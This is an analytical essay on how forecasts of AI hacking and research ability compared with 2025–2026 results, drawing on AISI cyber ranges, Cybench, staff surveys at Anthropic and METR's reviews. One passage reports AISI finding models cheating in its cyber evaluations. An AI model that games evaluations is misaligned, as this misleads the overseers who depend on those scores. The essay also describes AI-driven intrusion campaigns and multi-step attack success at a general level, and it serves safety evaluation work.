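The clearest result of the year came from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, which made the range somewhat easier. Because a model either solves the range or fails, the result can also exaggerate a moderate improvement, as results on ExploitGym can.

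AISI wrote on December 1 that progress since April had been "striking" and that there was no evidence the acceleration would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The later models support this. GPT-6 Astra made large gains on almost every test that still had room for them, whereas a single jump in April should have been followed by only modest gains. The pace itself therefore more likely than not changed at some point between late 2025 and April 2026.

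Nobody has shown by how much the 2026 models broke the trend. AISI does not appear to have published a new doubling time since the summer, and its old task suite can hardly provide one because Mythos Preview already completed the longest tasks on every attempt. According to its list of posts, AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to test.

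A new trend line needs tasks that the best models still fail. FrontierCyber has plenty, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 30% of the Medium challenges, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. But Irregular's published comparison covers only two models, which is too few to establish a trend. The difficulty levels are also a problem, because Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones.

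## How forecasts with numbers turned out, inside the companies and outside

Anyone who fits a trend line after a new model's results are known can choose where the line starts, which partly determines how surprising the model looks. Writing down a numerical forecast beforehand prevents this. In early 2025, several groups made such forecasts for hacking ability. They all used Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, so their forecasts can be checked against the same result.

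### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a public forecasting survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) summarised the 421 respondents' answers in May 2025, and Epoch AI scored them after the year ended. The organisers had told respondents that the best Cybench score so far was 35%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%.

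That is an error of 20 percentage points. Since points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, give a fairer measure of the missed progress:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

35%: ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62
62%: ln(0.62 ÷ 0.38) = 0.49
82%: ln(0.82 ÷ 0.18) = 1.52

The median forecaster expected a gain of 1.11 in log-odds, about half the actual gain of 2.14. The odds rose more than eightfold, rather than the expected threefold. At the pace forecasters expected, the best score would have reached 82% about eleven months later than it did.

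The survey also covered three other benchmarks with percentage scores. The last column of this table shows the gain forecasters expected divided by the gain that occurred, both in log-odds.

| Benchmark | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.52 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.73 |
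| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.99 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.44 |

Respondents also forecast the best score on RE-Bench well. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 is the level of a human expert. They expected 1.1, and the best model scored 1.13.

Hacking was the worst miss, though the others were not all as good as they look. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which makes that forecast too low as well. The programming forecast was too high by 7 points, about a third of the Cybench error. In log-odds it was about half the Cybench error, because the scores were nearer the top of the scale. (The baseline for programming was also unsettled, since OpenAI announced a much higher score for its o3 model while the survey was open.)

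Part of the Cybench error came from the survey itself. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the expected gain of 1.11 to the log-odds of 45% gives a forecast of 71%. If respondents made their forecasts by adding a gain to the figure they were given, the outdated record accounts for about 9 of the 20 points of error. Even from the correct starting point, they would have expected only about two-thirds of the progress that followed.

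AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through X and its newsletter, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who held that view gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate overall, and they still underestimated progress in hacking. Epoch AI concluded from respondents' comments that the likely reasons were a failure to extend existing trends and a belief that companies would hide high scores.

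The forecasters were less accurate about the consequences of AI than about most test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may therefore not be especially good at predicting harm, which also depends on what people do with the models.

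### A forecast from a formula

The programming forecast in Meserole's testimony comes from a paper that also contains a hacking forecast. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used no human judgement about particular tests. They worked in two steps, starting from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models and choose the one they prefer. These choices give each model an Elo rating, similar to a chess player's. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time, and then an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score:

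rating = a + b × release date
score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(c + d × rating))

In the second formula, the log-odds of a score equal c + d × rating. The rating rises in a straight line over time, so the method assumes that the log-odds of the best models' scores rise by the same amount every month. It uses the rating to estimate that amount.

Pimpale and colleagues first tested this method on past models. They divided 38 models into four groups by release order and predicted each group's scores on six general benchmarks using only earlier models. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points using Elo ratings, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from release dates. Another summary of a model's general ability had a slightly smaller error, 8.2 points, but it required benchmark results that many leading models lacked.

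They then ran 17 models on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools. They used these results to make a "low-elicitation" forecast, which assumes that nobody works hard to get the best out of a model, and added the best scores from public leaderboards to make a "high-elicitation" forecast. For January 2026, the low-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 55% and the high-elicitation forecast was 66%.

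The higher forecast is the right one to compare with the record score of 82%, and it was 16 points too low. This error is well above the typical error in the researchers' trials on past data, though those trials used different kinds of test and some involved forecasts only two months ahead. On RE-Bench, the researchers forecast 0.73 and the result was 1.13. Only the programming forecast was too high, at 87% against an actual score of 80.9%.

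They also estimated when models would reach certain scores:

| Milestone | Central estimate | 95% interval | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | by April 7, 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | by April 7, 2026 |
| Expert level on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | by the end of 2025 |

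The programming estimate was very accurate, but the Cybench estimate was about eight months too late. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks the company ran, in each of ten trials. This puts the date in the first month of the forecast interval, or outside the interval if an earlier model had already passed 90% in the winter. Counting this as a hit, all three outcomes fell within their intervals, but that is less impressive because the intervals covered two, three and almost eight years.

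This weakens Meserole's argument that the industry had a reliable forecast. Someone who read the whole paper in February 2025 would have had an excellent estimate for programming but would have expected strong hacking scores most of a year later than they came. The researchers did warn that their predictions might be too conservative because their method ignored the new reasoning models.

Dean, who helped run the AI Digest survey, came much closer two months later in the security supplement to *AI 2027*.

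| Forecaster | Date | Cybench forecast for the end of 2025 | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | by January 2025 | 62% | +20 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | February 2025 | 66% | +16 points |
| Dean | April 2025 | 80% | +2 points |

Dean's 2-point error makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because Dean allowed up to ten attempts per task, which makes a high score easier. Dean also had a few more months of results to work from. All three forecasts were too low, as was Dean's next one, for the end of 2026. These errors are hardly independent, because they all concern Cybench, a single test of 40 tasks.

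### Forecasting a company's own risk ratings

The AI Digest survey also asked about risk ratings, which are closer to what safety policies depend on than a benchmark score is. OpenAI's policy of 2023 rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. Respondents gave the probability that the highest rating in each area would rise by the end of 2025. Epoch AI judged that three of the ratings had risen, and OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion. The Brier scores of the median forecasts, where lower is better, are:

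cybersecurity, from Low to Medium, 60%: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
model autonomy, from Low to Medium, 65%: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12
chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from Medium to High, 30%: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster, and the weapons question accounts for most of the poor result. Without it, the average is 0.14. Its resolution is also the most disputable of the three. OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that they would be unable to resolve the question because the new version defined the category differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a Yes.

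The cybersecurity forecast scores well, but it had little to do with the abilities that caused alarm in 2026. Medium was the second-lowest rating, and OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, had reached it before the April rewrite. Respondents had given a 60% chance to something that happened in the first few months of a year. They were also predicting an announcement by OpenAI, which some thought the company would be reluctant to make.

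On weapons, many respondents doubted that a model could give much practical help to people without expertise. Epoch AI thinks they were wrong, since GPT-5.2 seems able to. It adds that this fits a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk, in which both biology experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) drastically underestimated how much help AI would give. The survey's forecasts on hacking were also too low.

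### A good forecaster's quick retreat

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third out of the 421 people in the survey. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast how long a software task the best model could complete half the time by the end of the year, on METR's time-horizon scale. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

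Cotra gave up on this forecast within weeks, and explained why in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Opus 4.6 came out in early February with a horizon of about 12 hours. Its 95% interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

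The first forecast rested on a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year. Cotra worked out afterwards what other choices would have given, starting from 5 hours:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 3.9 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Both of the newer trends gave results above Cotra's 80th percentile, so the range was too narrow even given what Cotra knew in January. The revised guess is four times the original, or two more doublings. At the 2025 pace, that makes the first forecast about seven months too slow.

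Cotra has corrected the forecast, but it can't be scored yet because the year has not ended, and it concerned software engineering rather than hacking. METR may also be unable to measure the result if its tasks are too easy by then. Still, Cotra published a median and a range for a specific date, then acknowledged the first evidence against them. No AI developer has publicly done the same for hacking.

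In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Cotra also made this vague event precise by defining it as the point when firing every human on a company's technical staff would slow its progress by only 25%. People could still disagree about whether that had happened, but they would be disagreeing about the size of the slowdown.

### What staff know that outsiders don't

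A developer's staff ought to beat all of these forecasters. During training, they can watch a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and they can test checkpoints before anyone decides whether to release the model. They also know how much computing power the next model will get and which new training methods have worked in small experiments.

The record on biological weapons suggests that this knowledge helps. Survey respondents thought a High rating was unlikely in 2025, but early that year OpenAI wrote in its report on Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It expected them to cross the High threshold soon, and in July it released a model with that rating. OpenAI could base its forecast on test results, but it also decided what counted as High.

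The best public account of what insiders can see comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the assessment, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, the computing power used for training, about 15 staff interviews and "forecasts of a future model's metrics". So at least one developer makes numerical forecasts of its next model, but nobody outside has seen how they turned out.

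Much of the insiders' advantage comes from seeing unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. If staff see a model four months before outsiders do, its time horizon is nearly one doubling ahead of the latest model outsiders can see, at the rate AISI estimated in February. An employee could seem to forecast remarkably well by describing a model that already exists, as may have happened with Anthropic's March post on Firefox.

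These hidden results can also change how a trend looks. Using only public models, Anthropic had estimated that its progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was 1.9 because it included the newer models. As thezvi argues, someone who saw only the public models could still believe that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. That is hard to believe once the unreleased models are included. These figures measure general ability, but they bear directly on whether the April jump was a one-off.

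Access to information does not remove bias. A 2025 METR experiment, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, shows how badly people can judge a tool they use every day. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured times is a reason to distrust any survey of this kind.

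Employees of an AI company face further pressures, which can push their forecasts up or down. Those who are proud of a model, or who own shares in the company, may overrate it. Someone who knows that a high answer will trigger expensive safeguards or delay a release has a reason to give a low one.

### The surveys behind two safety judgements

Anthropic has used its employees' opinions as evidence in formal risk assessments. When it assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had already saturated most of the company's tests for autonomous research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to decide whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic asked them to forecast whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

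The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and said they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this survey. An answer of "less than 50%" could mean one chance in a thousand or nearly one in two, and a company trying to show that a risk is very low needs to know which. Anthropic opened the survey by telling staff that it was a main input for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and people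 may feel more pressure in a conversation with a colleague than when filling in a form. One of the five people it followed up with never directly gave the lower answer. METR also thought 16 people were too few, and doubted that staff who had not used the model for long could judge how good it might become with better tools.

The answers are almost useless for scoring. If the event does not happen, a forecast of "less than 50%" could have a Brier score anywhere from 0 to 0.25, so we can't distinguish an excellent forecaster from one who is close to guessing. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people give any percentage.

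METR did agree that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. It concluded that the evidence Anthropic had presented was inadequate to show this. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. It did not use the right or remove anything.)

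Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to those five people, as had happened last time, but it left the answers unchanged.

Before anyone followed up, 5 of 16 employees had given a higher answer for Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 had done so for Mythos Preview. The samples are tiny, and the wording may have differed. But the raw answers barely changed, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a larger jump in ability than most of its earlier releases. The survey would not have been much help in predicting that jump.

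Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than working without AI, and the average answer was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if it meant that the model was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. By October, employees using the company's best internal model put the figure at about twelvefold. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, because they came from quick polls on the company's messaging system and because an individual's speed differs from a company's.

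In April, Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in personal productivity would speed up overall progress by less than two times, because research also needs computing power. It thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that rule implies a pace about 1.6 times the old one at a reported 12-fold gain. METR later estimated that the pace had risen 1.9-fold and that AI accounted for around 80% of the increase, which implies a pace of about 1.7 times the old one from AI alone. The rule therefore held up surprisingly well, if the polls of staff are informative, but the productivity that staff reported tripled in six months.

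### How fast Anthropic was really moving

Anthropic was more cautious about forecasting the pace of progress. In its April report on Mythos Preview, it combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and found that the recent slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. Anthropic credited the gains to human researchers, not AI, and wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

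In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent about eleven weeks examining the company's data. On November 5 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

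METR also published a review of the August risk report on the same day. It had compared the public version with a private one and with other internal data, and said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This matters for judging a developer's forecasts because the August report mostly described the present, and outsiders who get too low a figure for a company's current rate of progress will extrapolate from the wrong starting point.

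The amount by which the August report understated the pace is not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own.

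There are reasons to doubt the factor of two. The index consists of tasks that are easy to mark, and models may improve fastest on such tasks. METR also thinks that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress later look like acceleration.

Outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, METR's team had not foreseen a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. METR's 95% interval for the rise in benchmark scores starts at 1.5. Those forecasters did not have the internal data, so this is some evidence that insiders were better placed to make forecasts. But the company revised its published statements upwards only as the results came in, so there is no evidence here that insiders predicted the speed-up.

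### The missing forecast of hacking

These surveys and reviews all concern how far AI can automate research. None of them collected staff forecasts of when a model would be able to write working exploits or take over a network. Faster research does bring such abilities sooner. If the pace of research doubles, an ability expected in twelve months arrives in six. But a company could measure its overall pace perfectly and still not foresee which skill would improve most, and Anthropic seems not to have foreseen this before April.

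Anthropic's regular risk reports are not designed to fill this gap. The August report covered autonomous AI, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report left cyberattacks out of its main threat categories, months after the company had withheld a model largely because it was good at hacking.

Developers sometimes publish forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of general ability. Anthropic's best known forecast, that AI would match people across the board by early 2027, was the subject of a long online discussion, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. One participant called the forecast a slightly stale "company line" and expected Anthropic to revise it or quietly stop mentioning it. If a company can drop a forecast this way, it risks little of its reputation by publishing one.

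No developer appears to have published a numerical forecast of hacking ability by its own staff, with a date and a probability or range, and then reported how it turned out. The closest are the warnings already described, such as OpenAI's "near future" and Cheng and colleagues' "next 6-12 months". METR saw some internal forecasts of Anthropic's next model, but it is unknown whether any covered hacking. The public forecast for Cybench at the end of 2025 was 62%, and no company has said what its own staff would have predicted.

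## Why the forecasts missed

A few dozen of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey explained their Cybench forecasts, and their comments suggest two reasons why the median was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found that respondents tended to point to Cybench's difficulty rather than extrapolate from its rising scores. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would make their model look dangerous and bring them under scrutiny.

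The survey asked about published scores, so people who expected developers to withhold results gave lower answers even if they expected strong models. For example, someone who thought a model would reach 80%, but that its developer probably wouldn't publish the score, might have answered 60%. Anthropic did publish its Cybench scores, as evidence that Claude could help defenders. The organisers could have separated the two beliefs by asking one question about what the best model would score and another about whether anyone would publish that score.

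Better extrapolation would have closed only part of the gap. Pimpale and colleagues' formula extended the trend, and its forecast was only four points closer to the actual result than the survey's median. The survey's respondents did extrapolate when they forecast AI companies' revenue, but many seem to have assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. A forecaster in January 2025 who did more than note that a test was hard would probably still have expected too little progress in hacking.

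### How small gains complete a long attack

Forecasters who extend a trend also have to choose what to measure. An all-or-nothing score can stay near zero and then jump. Suppose an attack on a test network has 32 steps, like AISI's range "The Last Ones", and a model completes each step independently with probability p. If one failure ends the attempt, the model's chance of finishing is p³², which is small until p is close to 1 and then rises steeply.

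| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, reliability rises by nine percentage points, the average number of steps completed triples, and the chance of finishing rises 21-fold. Counting only finished attacks would therefore have shown almost no progress and then a great deal, even while the average number of steps rose steadily.

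Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out the general rule. Under the same assumptions, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, H is 69 steps at 99% reliability, about 138 at 99.5% and about 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task. A time horizon can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short tests creep from 99% to 99.5% and seem to have stalled.

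AISI's results on "The Last Ones" can be read this way. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. AISI later compared Opus 4.6 with the early version of Mythos Preview at up to 100 million tokens. The last two columns of this table give the reliability per step that would produce each average and the resulting chance of finishing.

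| Model and token limit | Average steps | Implied reliability per step | Implied chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | 63.0% | below one in a million |
| Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | 91.2% | 5% |
| Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | 95.3% | 22% |
| Mythos Preview, 100 million | 22 | 97.6% | 46% |

On these figures, Mythos Preview failed about half as often per step as Opus 4.6. That is a large improvement, but it sounds less abrupt than "the first model to take over the network."

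The steps of a real attack, though, are neither independent nor equally hard. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts and Mythos Preview finished three, both below the implied rates. With so few attempts, this could be bad luck, or a few late steps could be much harder than the rest. A model that cannot do one step has no chance of finishing, however good it is at the other 31. When a later model learns that step, it may suddenly complete the whole range, and a smooth curve through earlier averages would not have predicted when.

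Models can also try again after a failure. If a model that fails one step in ten gets a second, independent try at each step it fails, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing the whole task rises from 3% to 72%. A higher token limit allows more second tries, which may be one reason AISI's results depend so much on that limit.

A model's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total of the numbers as the words came up turn by turn. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. When models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the seven in this experiment was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. The researchers then varied the number of mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers. Models made more new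 mistakes when the record contained more of them, and larger models had the same problem.

Reasoning greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A forecaster who extrapolated from how errors accumulated in the models of early 2024 would have badly underestimated the models of 2025.

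Data on longer and more varied tasks point the other way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's software tasks fairly well. If H is the length of task a model completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/H), just as a radioactive sample decays. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve with one more parameter, k, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

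success rate = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

A constant failure rate means k = 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, which means that failures become less frequent as a task goes on. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. On a task four times as long as H, the chance of success is 6% with a constant failure rate and 20% with k = 0.6. On a task a quarter as long as H, it is 84% with a constant failure rate and 74% with k = 0.6.

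Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain Hamilton's result, even if models don't get better as they work. If a model finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible, it fails the nearly impossible ones early, and the attempts still going after several hours are mostly on the easy ones. This would also reconcile the result with Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which every step was equally hard. But METR's own S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two curves give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time. A forecast of near-certain success based on a 50% horizon therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

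A careful forecaster could still have done better than most people did in early 2026. By February the best run on "The Last Ones" had reached step 22 of 32, and runs given more tokens were still completing more steps. That was good reason to expect a full completion within the year. Predicting the month would have required knowing the reliability per step to within a percentage point or two.

### Whether skills can be predicted from scale

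The same arithmetic lies behind an older dispute about whether researchers can predict a large model's skills from those of smaller models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that small models lacked and large ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' scores. For example, models got sums wrong almost every time until they reached a certain size, then started getting them right.

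In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that most of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model must get every digit of an answer right, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden rise in the score, just as steady improvement on each step does in a 32-step attack. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

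A sudden jump in an all-or-nothing score can reflect a real increase in danger. A half-finished exploit is usually worth little to an attacker, so the all-or-nothing score is often a better measure of the danger than the partial score. Forecasters should predict the partial score and then estimate what it implies for finished attacks, though this conversion adds uncertainty.

A 2025 experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives some support to both sides. They compared models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nearly all the models got the first step of the running total right almost every time, so a short test would have shown hardly any difference between them. But larger models could keep up the running total for clearly more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink as size increased. The researchers did not fit a formula because they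 had at most four sizes from each family.

Developers also now change more than a model's size. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are equally large, and the difference between four steps and a hundred came from training the model to reason and letting it write at length before answering. A curve of skill against size would have missed that improvement completely. Pimpale and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting from a model's general ability, but they missed by more on Cybench than they typically had in their trials on general benchmarks. General ability therefore seems fairly predictable, and a particular skill less so, at least when new training methods affect some skills more than others.

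Anthropic had almost no earlier results from which to forecast progress in exploit development. Leaked material described Mythos Preview as part of a new class of models larger than Opus, so the staff knew that a bigger model was coming. But Opus 4.6's two successes on the Firefox bugs, though they showed that the skill existed, were far too few to show how fast it was growing.

### A skill that no team set out to build

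Companies plan for what they are trying to improve. A team that trains a model to write better code has coding targets, a budget, and probably a forecast. If hacking improves as a side effect, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview, no team will have set a target for it.

Anthropic knew about this side effect well before April 2026. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported better scores on cyber tests and wrote that this "was to be expected given general improvements in coding capability". But it's possible to know that coding gains help with hacking without knowing how much. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which had early access to Mythos Preview and two other new models, estimated that they were about 50% more efficient at coding than their predecessors. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the company thought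 this was enough to turn a helpful assistant into an autonomous operator. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such operators, and "efficiency" could mean several things. Still, the remark illustrates the difficulty, because a forecaster could have predicted the 50% gain without foreseeing its consequences.

After the launch of Mythos Preview, Palo Alto Networks also forecast that attackers would have comparable capabilities in six months. It soon said this timetable had "accelerated significantly", but gave no new date.

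Hacking beat the survey's forecast for 2025 while coding fell short, and Mythos Preview then stood out far more in hacking than in programming. If hacking were simply a by-product of coding, the two should have improved together. One explanation is that writing an exploit takes many steps that must all succeed, so a modest gain in coding was enough for the model to complete whole exploits. Another is that Anthropic's training included more material relevant to hacking than readers would infer from the phrase "not explicitly trained". Nobody outside the company can tell which is right. In either case, a developer could assign someone to ask, before each training run, how the planned gains in coding would help an attacker.

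### Tests that bring out too little

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. The group, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state, got into a small number of them. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

Two weeks later, on September 29, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card reported that, according to the experts who had tested the model, it was "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". But the attackers had already run an operation that most people would call mostly autonomous, using an earlier Claude model that did worse on Anthropic's cyber tests.

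The card was too reassuring, but the case doesn't show how much weak testing contributed. Anthropic's testers may have under-elicited Claude by putting in less effort than the attackers, who had built their own software around the model and had a strong reason to keep improving it. However, Anthropic had probably detected the campaign before it finished the card. Its staff may have decided that an operation needing human approval at key points was not "mostly autonomous", or that one relying on common tools was not "advanced". If so, the error was in what they chose to rule out, because they assessed whether the model could do sophisticated things when the group had used it to do simple things very quickly.

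Controlled comparisons better show how large the effect is. Riegler and colleagues cite a study of AgentFlow, a program that automatically redesigns the tools and instructions around a model. On a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the same model solved between 20% and 80%, depending on which publicly ranked set of tools it had. AISI found that raising the token limit on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

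A measurement that is too low makes a forecast miss only if testers put in more effort before the result comes in, or if people read a forecast of test scores as a forecast of what attackers will do. Pimpale and colleagues allowed for more effort with a separate, higher forecast, but the record score still exceeded it. Adding a fixed correction to old results would not have been enough, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

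This error is probably the most avoidable, because its main cause is money. Forecasters can state the budget their forecast assumes, and developers can pay for a few very long runs before reporting that a model cannot do something. But neither can anticipate every tool that a determined group will build over several months.

### Tests that are too easy

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated only that its time horizon for software tasks was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Just five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so the estimate depended on a handful of results. The ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings apart. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who started from the low end would have expected any given horizon almost eleven months later than one who started from the high end.

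Public hacking tests had the same problem earlier. Armadin is a small company that uses AI to test its customers' defences. Its co-founder David Slater told Axios that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). By the last quarter of 2025, the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin benefits from saying so, and most published scores were still below the maximum at that point. But if a small company could beat the benchmarks in a month, the published scores already understated what models could do.

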